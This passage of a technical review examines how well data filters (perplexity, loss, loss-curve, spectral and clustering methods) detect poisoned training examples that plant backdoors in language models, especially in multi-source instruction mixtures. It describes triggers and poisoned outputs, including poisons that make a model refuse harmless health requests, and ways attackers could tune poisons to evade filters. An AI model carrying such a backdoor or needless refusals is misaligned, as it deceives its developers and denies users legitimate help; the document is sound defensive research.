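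Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, published a fuller test in October 2026. BenchDoor is a family of attacks in which the poisoned training data also raise the model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use them. The researchers tested three tasks, all with dirty-label poisons:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The trigger was the format of the option labels, "(A)" in place of "A.", and the poisoned answer was always the content of the first option.
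- TweetEval asks for the sentiment of tweets. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the poisoned label was always "negative".
- FalseReject contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The triggers were two health topics, and the poisoned response was a refusal.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each input and treated high perplexity as suspicious. They compared the poisoned inputs with an equal number of clean ones from the same task and measured recall at a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

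| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.80% |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

The filter did worse than guessing on all three tasks. Its score was closest to 0.5 on MMLU, which makes sense because the poisoned and clean questions came from the same pool and the trigger changed only the option labels. The TweetEval poisons differed from the clean data in style as well as topic. Tweets are full of usernames, hashtags and misspellings that GPT-2 predicts badly, whereas the AI-topic poisons were probably machine-written and read more like ordinary prose. Some of the gap therefore reflects where the texts came from, and the score would probably be closer to 0.5 if an attacker used real tweets about AI.

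The FalseReject result is harder to interpret because the training set was a mixture of 12,000 general examples from Tülu 3 and 1,300 requests on sensitive subjects. At the 2% poisoning rate of the main experiments, 266 of those requests were poisoned and 1,034 were clean. Wu and colleagues do not specify which clean examples they used for the comparison. If they sampled from the whole training set, about 92% of the clean examples came from Tülu 3, and the low AUROC may mostly show that short health questions are easier to predict than a broad range of prompts. If they sampled only from the 1,034 clean requests on sensitive subjects, the poisons were unusually predictable even compared with similar requests.

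They also tested a filter that Wan and colleagues had used, which ranks examples by the loss on the response. After the model had trained on the poisoned data for two epochs, the filter's AUROC was 0.029 on MMLU and 0.000 on the other two tasks, where virtually every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. The AUROC was so low because the model had by then learned the poisoned responses very well.

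An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1 if the developer knows to reverse the ranking. Treating low scores as suspicious would give AUROCs of 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916 for input perplexity, and 0.971 or higher for the loss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but did not test this.

### Three tasks in one ranking

Wu and colleagues ranked each task separately. If a developer pooled the tasks, a filter that deletes the highest scores would probably delete mostly tweets, because the clean median for TweetEval is more than nine times that for MMLU.

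Reversing the filter would not solve the problem. The median poisoned tweet has a perplexity of 59, which is low for a tweet but more than twice the median for a clean exam question. The typical FalseReject poison, at 35, is also above that median. In a pooled ranking, both kinds of poison rank above clean exam questions and below clean tweets.

A rough model can estimate the size of this effect. In this model, the logarithm of perplexity follows a normal distribution in each task, with the same spread for clean and poisoned inputs. The published medians and AUROC values determine that spread. The model predicts a recall of 2.6% for the MMLU test and almost zero for the other two, close to the measured 2.80%, 0% and 0%. The table below gives its predictions for a mixture with equal numbers of clean examples from each task, where every rule deletes 5% of the clean data.

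| Rule | MMLU poisons found | TweetEval poisons found | FalseReject poisons found | Clean examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% of the mixture | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 15% of TweetEval |
| Lowest 5% of the mixture | 23% | 3% | 3% | 15% of MMLU |
| Highest and lowest 2.5% of the mixture | 13% | 1% | 1% | 7.5% each of MMLU and TweetEval |
| Lowest 5% of each task | 9% | 57% | 62% | 5% of each task |
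| Highest and lowest 2.5% of each task | 6% | 45% | 50% | 5% of each task |

These are estimates, and the FalseReject column depends on which clean examples were used, which is unclear. But the difference between the second and fourth rows is large. With the same poisons, scores and direction, recall on TweetEval is 57% if the developer ranks tweets against other tweets and 3% if the developer ranks them against all the data.

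ONION has a similar problem because its suspicion score is the difference between two raw perplexities. If deleting a word lowers a text's perplexity by 10%, the drop is 23 for a typical clean tweet in Wu and colleagues' data and 2.5 for a typical exam question. A single threshold would therefore flag words in tweets far more readily. Taking the difference between logarithms would correct for this, but not for text length. In a longer text, each word has less influence on perplexity, but there are more words that might cross the threshold.

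The scoring model may not suit every source. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applies ONION to code and replaces GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but is trained on code. A developer with a mixed dataset could also choose a suitable model for each source, but the perplexities would not be on the same scale, so a single threshold for the pooled data would make little sense.

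### Cutting both tails

Some poisons raise perplexity and others lower it, so a developer who does not know the attack could delete examples from both ends of the perplexity ranking. This would catch rare-token triggers at the top and some unusually fluent poisons at the bottom. BhashaGuard's filter, for instance, could use the 5th percentile of its clean reference set as a cutoff, as well as the 95th.

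Deleting 5% at each end, rather than at only one, doubles the number of clean examples lost, and would remove about 94,000 examples from a clean dataset as large as Tülu 3. The developer can keep the total at 5% by deleting 2.5% at each end, but then finds fewer of the poisons at either end. In the rough model, recall within TweetEval falls from 57% to 45%.

The lower tail also contains legitimate outliers, but they differ from those in the upper tail. Code had low perplexity in the Pile, and long files scored lower than short ones, so a single low-perplexity cutoff across all sources could remove long programs. Polished explanations and stock refusals are also easy to predict, but a developer who wants the model to write clearly and refuse consistently has little reason to delete them. In a mixture with many model-written responses, the lowest-scoring ones may just be those closest in style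 to the scoring model.

Two-sided cuts still miss poisons whose perplexity is normal for their source. In the rough model, for example, even a cut within the task finds only about 6% of the MMLU poisons. An attacker who can run GPT-2 can also check a poison's perplexity before submitting it and rewrite the text until its perplexity is in the middle of the range. Layek and colleagues set a similar limit on their own poisons, but it restricted the rise in perplexity rather than the final value.

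## Loss filters

A loss filter also deletes the examples that a language model predicts worst, but it uses the model in training instead of an outside one. For an instruction p and a response r of n tokens, the loss is

L(p, r; θ) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights at the time of measurement. The exponential of this number is the perplexity of the response given the instruction, so the formula itself is nothing new. But GPT-2 has not trained on the dataset, and an example keeps the same GPT-2 perplexity whatever else the dataset contains. The model in training has learned from the other examples, including the poisoned ones. Its loss shows how well a response fits what the rest of the data teach, and the loss changes as training goes on.

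A loss filter can catch poisoned examples that read well. "I hate Joe Biden" is ordinary English and "positive" is an ordinary label, but a model that has started to learn sentiment analysis gives "positive" a low probability after that sentence, so the loss is high.

### High loss as a sign of wrong labels

Wan and colleagues proposed this filter as a defence against their own attack. They added 100 dirty-label poisons with the "James Bond" trigger to their sentiment and toxicity data and trained a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct model, a version of the language model T5, for two epochs (passes over the data). The 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss contained half of the poisons. After they removed these examples and retrained, the model mislabelled 35.2% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, compared with 92.8% without a defence. Validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

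The training set had about 5,000 examples, so the filter deleted roughly 315, of which 50 were poisoned. That gives a precision of about 16% and a false-positive rate slightly above 5%.

Stopping training early worked about as well. A model trained on all the poisons for only two epochs mislabelled 21.4% of the triggered texts, and its validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs. Both defences rely on the observation that the model learned the ordinary task sooner than the backdoor.

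The test favored the filter in two ways. First, the attack picks strongly negative sentences and labels them "positive", so its poisons are close to the worst errors a sentiment model could see. Second, the responses are labels of about one word, so the wrong label is the whole response. In a long mathematical solution with one wrong number at the end, averaging would dilute the high loss on that number, just as it dilutes a single strange word in a perplexity filter. The filter would probably miss such a poison, even though its label is just as wrong.

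### When to measure

The filter is very sensitive to the checkpoint, the saved model state used to compute the losses. Wan and colleagues report how much of the training set they would have to delete to remove half of the poisoned examples.

| Checkpoint | Data deleted to remove half of the poisons |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% |
| After 2 epochs | 6.3% |
| After 6 epochs | 53.2% |
| Random deletion, for comparison | 50% |

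Before training, the model does every task badly, so clean and poisoned examples both have high losses. After six epochs, it has learned the poisoned examples, and their losses are low. The filter works only between these points, when the model has learned the task but not yet the backdoor.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows how easy it is to miss this window. It tested the filter on an attack whose poisoned responses are refusals. The researchers trained Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and deleted the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poisons, about as many as random deletion would. They suggest that the model had already learned to refuse during its earlier safety training, so refusals never had high loss. That is plausible, and it would be a problem for mixtures that contain a lot of safety data. But the filter had done no better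 on ordinary wrong labels after six epochs, so the late checkpoint could also explain the result.

The best number of epochs also differs between training runs. Two epochs was the best of the three checkpoints for the James Bond poisons, but it was already too late for those of Wu and colleagues, where the filter's AUROC was close to 0. Two epochs on 5,000 examples is only as much training as about 1% of one epoch on a mixture as large as Tülu 3. A developer has no obvious way to choose the right checkpoint without known poisons to test on.

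### Several sources, one checkpoint

In a mixture, the right moment may differ between sources. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of ten question-answering and reasoning datasets, with 1,800 examples from each, and measured validation accuracy every quarter of an epoch. With Qwen3 8B, accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, and after 2.75 epochs on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. These are peaks in validation accuracy, not measurements of training loss, but they indicate that a model can stop improving on one source while it is still improving on another.

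A dataset's best stopping point also depends on the other datasets in the mixture. When Koh and colleagues dropped the first dataset to peak and continued training on the other nine, the best stopping points of those nine moved by 0.91 epochs on average across models. A developer who finds a good checkpoint on one mixture may have to search again after adding or removing a source.

How a model learns poisoned examples also seems to depend on the data they are mixed with. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned set may fail to install a backdoor when a model trains on it alone, but install one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In their explanation, the poisoned examples alone leave it ambiguous which feature goes with the bad behaviour, and the clean ones remove that ambiguity. A trial run on a suspicious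 source by itself could therefore mislead about how the model will learn the poison in the full mixture.

To see the effect on a loss filter, suppose a mixture has 8,000 clean chat examples, 2,000 clean but difficult mathematics examples, and 100 dirty-label poisons among the chat examples. In each group, the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the median losses are as follows.

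| Epoch | Chat | Mathematics | Poison | Ranking, highest loss first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | mathematics and poison, chat |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | mathematics, poison, chat |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | mathematics, chat, poison |

The model learns chat quickly and mathematics slowly. It makes little progress on the poison until it picks up the trigger, and then the poison's loss collapses. If the filter deletes 5% of the clean examples, its recall is:

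| Epoch | Chat alone | Chat and mathematics together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | 75% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

When the filter ranks only chat data, the choice of checkpoint makes a large difference, and epoch 2 is clearly the best. When the ranking also includes mathematics, clean examples appear at the top alongside the poisons at every checkpoint, and the filter finds only 15% of the poisons even at the best one. At epoch 2 it deletes about 500 clean examples, and all but about three are mathematics.

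Ranking chat examples only against other chat examples would restore the 75%, but epoch 2 would still not suit every source. A wrong answer stands out only after the model has learned to predict the right one, and at epoch 2 this model has made little progress on mathematics. Detecting poisoned mathematics examples would require a later checkpoint, by which time the chat poisons no longer stand out.

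This filter does not distinguish mislabelled data from difficult mathematics or text in a rare language, because the model predicts all of them badly. Subtracting the loss under a reference model could cancel out ordinary difficulty. Some developers look for the examples that such a filter deletes. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) ranks the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, another instruction dataset, by how hard they are for a model to learn, and trains on the hardest.

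Learning speeds also vary within a single source. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, recorded the loss of each example in MathInstruct, a collection of about 262,000 mathematics problems, at several points in training. The loss curves fell into distinct groups, even though every example was mathematics. For datasets with several sources, their method groups the curves of each source separately. The study aimed to choose good training data and involved no poison. Examples with similar curves on a 70-million-parameter model also had similar curves on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so a developer might be able to reduce the computation a loss filter needs by recording losses on a small model first. However, the shape of a group's curve could differ between the two models, so the best checkpoint for filtering might differ too.

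### Low loss as a sign of a backdoor

If the model eventually predicts poisons better than clean data, a filter could delete the examples with the lowest loss. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this idea during training. Whenever an example's loss falls below a set value, the method reverses the training step to raise the loss again. The loss on clean examples stays near that value, while the loss on backdoor examples falls well below it because the model learns them quickly. The method sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and later trains the model to unlearn them.

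Pretrained language models often behave differently. When *Setting the Trap* (2023) applied the method to them, under 20% of the examples the method set aside were poisoned. The paper's explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model most of what the task needs, so the task is easier to learn than the backdoor. This explanation agrees with what happened to the James Bond poisons early in training. Low loss is at best a late sign of poisoning, and a developer who measures it too soon will mostly delete easy clean examples.

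*SEEP* (2024) uses training dynamics only for its first step. It selects the 1% of examples that the model predicted most confidently over the course of training, then searches for similar examples. The researchers added the second step because clean and poisoned examples overlapped too much on confidence alone. In a mixed dataset, the most confident 1% could well be stock refusals or other formulaic answers, and the search would then find more clean examples like them.

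The clearest measurements of a low-loss filter come from code completion. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) poisoned 2% of a set of Python files so that a model trained on it would suggest insecure code. For most of the attacks, they made about 210 slightly different copies of each of 40 files. They trained CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter code model, on the poisoned set for one epoch and ranked whole files by perplexity under that model, treating low values as suspicious. They also ranked the files by perplexity under a clean copy of CodeGen, treating high values as suspicious.

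| Poisoned files | Suspicious score | Recall when deleting 2% of the data | Data deleted for 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 210 copies of each file, nine attacks | Low, poisoned model | 47–60% | 3–6% |
| 70 copies of each file, one attack | Low, poisoned model | 19% | 52% |
| Almost no near-duplicates, one attack | Low, poisoned model | 1% | about 72% |
| Near-duplicates, all ten attacks | High, clean model | 3% at most | 48% or more |
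| Random deletion, for comparison | None | 2% | 80% |

The low-loss filter helped when the poisons were near-copies of each other but was almost useless otherwise. Rubel and colleagues conclude that it mainly detects near-duplicates. The backdoors depended less on duplication than the filter did. Without near-duplicates, four of the six attacks the researchers retested still produced insecure code in 46% to 64% of completions when the trigger was present.

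The result in the third row comes from a single vulnerability and a small model, and more than duplication changed. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers pasted functions into unrelated files, and these odd combinations may have raised the loss on their own. The attack in the second row also works differently from the other nine. Even so, the conclusion makes sense, because a model trained on nearly the same file 210 times in one epoch has many chances to memorise it.

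They also tried to detect the trigger itself, which contained fixed text that the poisoned model predicts very well next to a random token that it predicts badly. They scored each file by its largest jump in perplexity from one token to the next, but had to delete over half of the data to reach 80% recall, apparently because ordinary code also has many such jumps.

In an instruction mixture, a low-loss filter would therefore mostly find repetition, which is often deliberate, as with the hardcoded prompts in Tülu 3. A developer who wants to remove near-duplicates can compare the texts directly, without training a model or guessing which checkpoint to use.

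### Comparing whole loss curves

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, do not assume that poisons have either higher or lower loss than clean data, and do not rely on a single checkpoint. In their tests on images, the model learned some poisons faster than clean data and others more slowly. Poisons from one attack, which blends random noise into images, were harder to learn than clean images when there were few of them and easier when there were many.

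Their filter, BaDLoss, needs 250 examples that the developer knows to be clean. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data for 30 epochs and record each example's loss after every epoch, which gives a curve of 30 values, sᵢ.
2. Find the 50 clean reference curves closest to sᵢ and compute the average distance to them, (1/50) · Σ ‖sᵢ − g‖, where g runs over those 50 curves.
3. Delete the 40% of examples with the largest average distance and retrain.

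BaDLoss can catch poisons that the model learns unusually fast or slowly. Alex and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of road-sign images, with six or seven attacks in the data at once. The average attack success rate after filtering was 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on GTSRB, compared with 64% and 84% for the other defences they tried. When they ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 one at a time, BaDLoss reduced the average rate from 79% to 4%. The rate was 81% with Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks only for low loss, so that approach can fail on images too. BaDLoss was less effective against single attacks on GTSRB, where the average rate after filtering was 33%.

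The filter deletes a lot of clean data. In the test with several attacks, about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so even with a perfect ranking the filter would have removed 35% of the clean ones. In the tests with one attack at a time, average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 92% to 85%. On a mixture the size of Tülu 3, the same setting would delete about 376,000 examples. A developer could delete a smaller share, but the published results do not show what share of the poisoned examples the filter would then catch. Alex and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows the method could adjust the trigger and the number of poisoned examples until the loss curves of those examples resemble clean ones, which may let the attacker evade the filter.

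They also warn that the filter may be more likely to delete examples from minority classes. The model has few such examples to learn from, so their loss may fluctuate during training and end up far from the reference curves. In an instruction mixture, examples from small languages and rare task types would face the same risk.

The reference set could add to this problem. If a developer drew 250 clean examples at random from Tülu 3, about 89 would be mathematics, but only 39 would be chat, 38 code, 30 safety and 27 multilingual. The filter compares each example with 50 reference curves, so for examples outside mathematics, some of those curves would have to come from other domains. This might not matter if the domains have similar curves. GTSRB has 43 classes, so there were fewer than six reference images per class on average, yet the filter still worked fairly well against several attacks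 at once. But the loss curves of a long proof and a two-sentence refusal probably differ more than those of two road signs.

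## Filters that cluster hidden representations

A loss filter reduces each example to one number, or at best to a curve. The model also computes a hidden representation of each example, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers produced by one of its layers. Examples that the model processes similarly tend to have similar representations, so poisons that share a trigger may lie close together even when their perplexity and loss are ordinary. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and CUBE are three well-known filters that search for such groups. All three were first developed for classifiers and search one class at a time, such as all reviews labelled "positive", but open-ended responses have no classes.

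### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the representations of a class vary most. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the representation R(xᵢ) of every example and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the unit vector v along which these centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation in each row.
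4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the highest-scoring 1.5ε of each class, where ε is the largest share of poison that the developer expects, and retrain.

Suppose a share ε of a class is poison and the average poison lies a distance d from the average clean example. This separation adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this increase is large enough, v points roughly along that line, and the poisons get high scores because they lie far from the class average. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if d² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. The constant 6 is loose, so the filter can also succeed at smaller distances.

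They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a small coloured mark as the trigger. In the main runs, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, and the filter missed between 0 and 57 of them. After retraining, the attack success rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean images. The developer does not know which class contains the poison, so the filter deletes the same share of every class, which is 375 images per class when one of the ten classes contains 250 poisoned images.

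The filter fails when the poisons lie close to clean examples of the same class. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it flagged 135 of 800 images in a class with 100 poisons, and for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisons. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the filter to models of code and still relies on classes, running it separately for each label.

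### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expect poisoned examples to form a separate cluster. They reason that a model labels a clean example by its ordinary features and a poisoned one by its trigger, and that this difference should be visible in the last hidden layer. For each class, their filter reduces the representations to ten dimensions and runs k-means with k = 2, which divides the points into two clusters so that each point is close to its cluster's centre.

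The algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the developer needs a rule for deciding if one of them is bad. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new model without the cluster and use it to label the cluster's examples. Clean examples mostly get the label they already had, while poisons mostly get the label of the class they came from.
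- **Size.** Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. In poisoned classes, the smaller cluster was usually about as large as the true share of poison.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, and eight of ten poisoned classes scored 0.13 or more, but the other two scored 0.10 and 0.09.

They recommend reclassification, which takes more computation than the other rules because it requires retraining. The silhouette score has done worse elsewhere. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found many clean sets of images that scored higher than sets containing backdoor examples.

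Activation clustering made no errors on a set of film reviews in which about 10% of the "negative" class was poisoned. The poisoned examples were positive reviews with the invented signature "travelerthehorse" at the end.

### CUBE

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, designed CUBE, a filter for text. It trains a classifier on the poisoned data, takes the last hidden state of each text and reduces it to ten dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then runs HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. For each label, CUBE keeps only the largest cluster.

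The test used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The last column gives the attack success rate after deleting all the poisoned examples and no others.

| Trigger | No filter | CUBE | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 24% | 15% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 46% | 32% |
| Writing style | 77% | 22% | 29% |

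CUBE was a nearly perfect filter for three of the four triggers, and accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed. The last two rows are the most useful because they show that a style can shift an example's hidden representation without changing its perplexity. ONION, the word-deletion test based on perplexity, did not lower the attack success rate for either of those triggers.

CUBE is much weaker when there is little poison. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it against six dirty-label attacks on SST-2 with 0.3% poison, or about 21 of 6,920 training sentences. CUBE lowered the attacks' success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points, perhaps because so few poisoned sentences don't form a cluster of their own.

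### Why mixed classes did not defeat the early filters

The first two papers tested whether variety within a class would hide the poison. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and hid poisoned cars in it. The filter removed every car in all eight runs. Chen and colleagues merged handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, and activation clustering still separated clean images from poisoned ones with about 99.9% accuracy.

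These results look encouraging for mixtures, but they probably depend on the shared label. Training a network to label both animals "pet" does not reward it for separating them. Chen and colleagues also say their digits overlapped in the hidden layer because the model never had to learn the differences between them. The poisons stayed separate because they resembled their original class, which the model did have to distinguish from the target.

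Instruction tuning removes this advantage. A model cannot answer a coding request the way it answers a greeting, so training rewards it for representing them differently. The clean examples in a mixture are therefore likely to form several groups.

### Responses without classes

Some researchers have run the filters on all the data at once. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* does this with activation clustering on a dataset of code. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, adapted CUBE to open-ended question answering. They trained the target model on the poisoned data for one epoch, clustered the last hidden states of all examples together and deleted the outliers.

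With Llama-2-7B, this version found every poisoned example but also deleted many clean ones. In a plot of FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, the clean examples formed two groups some distance apart, and so did the poisoned ones, which may be one reason for those deletions. If clean trivia questions can split like this, a mixture of code, mathematics and chat will probably split into more groups.

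On mixed data without labels, CUBE's original rule amounts to keeping only the largest cluster in the dataset. If each domain in Tülu 3 formed one cluster, the filter would keep the mathematics examples and delete the other 64% of the mixture. Under the same assumption, on Dolci Instruct SFT it would keep the logic puzzles and other verifiable reasoning and delete the other 78%. Its recall could still be high, because it would also delete every poisoned example outside the domain it kept.

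Spectral signatures can also be used without classes, but there is little evidence that they work this way. In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) computed representations of tweets about a respiratory virus with a ready-made sentence encoder, scored them along the top singular direction and flagged 873 of 50,285. They chose beforehand to flag about the top 2%, so this number does not indicate how much poison the data contained, and they do not report recall.

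### How a second source hides the poison

An invented example shows how pooling affects spectral signatures. Suppose a single-source dataset has 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The representations of clean and poisoned examples are each normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means are 6 apart. The poisons add 0.01 × 0.99 × 36 ≈ 0.36 to the variance along the line between the means, raising it to 1.36. The variance in every perpendicular direction is still 1, so the filter picks the direction that separates poisoned from clean examples.

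Now suppose 2,000 of the clean examples come from a second source. Its average lies 4 away from the main source's average, at right angles to the direction of the poisons. This adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 16 = 2.56 to the variance in the direction between the two averages, bringing the total to 3.56. The top direction now separates the two sources. In both cases, the developer correctly assumes 1% poison, so the filter deletes 150 examples.

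| | One source | Two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the poisons' direction | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Variance in the direction between sources | not applicable | 3.56 |
| Poisons deleted | 100 | 0 |
| Clean examples deleted from the main source | 50 | 0 or 1 |
| Clean examples deleted from the second source | not applicable | about 150 |

The poisoned examples have the same representations as before, but the filter no longer measures the direction in which they are unusual. In the direction it now measures, they look like any other example from the main source. To find 80 of them, the filter would have to delete about 82% of the clean data, so random deletion would work just as well. The filter disproportionately deletes clean examples from the smaller source because the overall average lies 3.2 from that source's centre and only 0.8 from the main source's.

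To determine the top direction again, the poisons would have to lie about 16 away instead of 6, or make up almost 8% of the data. Even a much smaller second source could cause this problem, since about 230 examples at a distance of 4 would add as much variance as the 100 poisons. The second source also raises σ² from 1 to about 3.6, which increases the distance at which Tran and colleagues' proof guarantees success from about 24 to 46.

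The same arithmetic shows how much the high share of poison helped the filter in the pets test. Two equal halves of a class, a distance D apart, add 0.25D² to the variance. Poisons at a distance d determine the top direction if D is less than 0.6d when they make up 10% of the data, but D must be less than 0.2d when they make up 1%.

A developer could also score examples along the second direction, which would find the poisons in this case. But the centres of k sources can differ in up to k − 1 directions, or 18 for the 19 sources of Tülu 3, and the developer would not know which direction came from an attacker. The developer could avoid relying on a single direction across the whole mixture by running the filter within each source or by comparing each example only with its nearest neighbours.

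Activation clustering would fail on the same data, and even on the single source. There, plain k-means with two clusters would cut the clean examples roughly in half, because this reduces the distances to the cluster centres more than splitting off 1% of the data does. The poisons would need to make up about 3% of the data before the algorithm isolated them. With two sources, it would separate the sources and leave about 98 of the 100 poisons in the larger cluster. The size rule would then delete nearly the whole second source if the developer thought that a fifth of the data might be poison, and nothing otherwise.

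### Activation clustering on a multitask speech model

The best evidence that this happens in trained models comes from research on speech. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a model that describes a recording, including its words and the speaker's gender, age and emotion. An audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a connecting module passes these to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers attacked one task at a time with dirty-label poisons, using a typewriter click as the trigger.

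| Task attacked | Poisoning rate | Attacker's chosen output | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 5% | a fixed sentence | 99% |
| Emotion | 7.5% | "angry" | 94% |
| Gender | 7.5% | "female" | 94% |
| Age | 7.5% | 25 | 94% |

They then ran activation clustering on the audio encoder's representations, reduced to 20 dimensions. For emotion and gender, they clustered the examples with the attacker's label. Transcripts and ages have no fixed classes, so in place of a class they used 10,000 clean recordings plus 500 poisoned ones for transcription, and speakers aged 18 to 32 for age.

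With two clusters, the filter failed on all four tasks. In the transcription, emotion and age tasks, it mostly separated men from women. One of the clusters in the age task was 98% male, and 35% of its recordings were poisoned, so deleting it would have removed almost two clean recordings for every poisoned one. In the gender task, the poisoned examples were men's recordings labeled "female". Separating men from women would have exposed them, but the clusters did not follow that division.

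Fortier and colleagues conclude that the representations group first by features of the tasks the model has learned, and only then by the backdoor. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of their own success. Their model never had to distinguish a 7 from an 8, whereas the speech model learned to recognise gender on all three of its datasets.

With four clusters, the filter did collect the poisons in a single cluster for every task. Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, which a developer could not do without knowing which examples were poisoned. More clusters also make it harder to tell which one holds the poisons. In one cluster of recordings labelled "angry", 84% were of people saying "It's eleven o'clock", because the actors in that dataset all read the same 12 sentences. A developer could easily mistake a repeated sentence like this for a trigger.

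Several features of speech models limit the comparison with instruction data. Each recording contains the answers to all the tasks, so gender varies within almost any class. An instruction example usually belongs to one task, and the main groups in a text mixture would more likely be domains or languages. A speaker's voice carries gender cues throughout a recording, while many properties of text appear in only a few words. The representations came from the audio encoder, and those of a language model might behave differently. The study also didn't train a single-task model for comparison, so gender might have dominated the clusters even without multitask training.

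The failure is more worrying because the poisoning rates were much higher than in most attacks on instruction data. With less poison, the backdoor would probably have influenced the clusters even less.

### What text experiments could add

The experiments on text did not use mixed datasets. Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on separate classification datasets, and Wu, Cheng and colleagues ran their version on four question-answering datasets one at a time. Pooling those four would be an easy next test. Two of them supply a passage with each question, and their inputs average 222 and 467 tokens, compared with 73 and 84 for the other two. The hidden states might well separate inputs with a passage from those without one before they separate poisoned inputs from clean ones.

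Clustering may be more useful for deciding which examples to read than which to delete. Chen and colleagues list the most typical words in each text cluster. For the poisoned film reviews, the list included the invented signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. A reviewer who saw a cluster full of Python keywords would recognise it as code and keep it. But these word lists would not reveal poisons inside a large clean cluster, where k-means would leave them in the two-source example.

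## Filters that use gradients or the wording of responses

A hidden representation shows how a model processes an example, while a gradient shows how training on the example would change the model's weights. Two recent filters, GraCeFul and GradSentry, compute gradients before training starts, so the developer doesn't have to find the right checkpoint. A third filter, RFTC, compares the words of the responses and doesn't use the model being trained. Researchers have tested all three on short answers or translations, with poisons that append a fixed sentence to otherwise normal responses.

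The gradient of a whole model has billions of entries, so GraCeFul and GradSentry use only the output layer. This is a matrix W that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, write its gradient for a sequence of T tokens as

∇L = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where hₜ is the hidden state at position t, pₜ is the list of probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, and eₜ has a 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Each row of the gradient belongs to one token in the vocabulary. If a response contains a token that the model didn't expect, the row for that token gets large entries, so the gradient depends heavily on the wording of the response.

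### GraCeFul and its two clusters

Wu, Cheng and colleagues, who adapted CUBE to open-ended answers, designed GraCeFul as an alternative to it. They start from the observation that a backdoor maps many different inputs to one output. This is a simpler pattern than ordinary question answering, and earlier work suggests that models learn it faster. The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient of every training example. For Llama-2-7B, this is a matrix of about 131 million numbers.
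2. Apply a two-dimensional cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of wave patterns, and keep the 1/64 of the result that describes the slowest waves.
3. Reduce what is left to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
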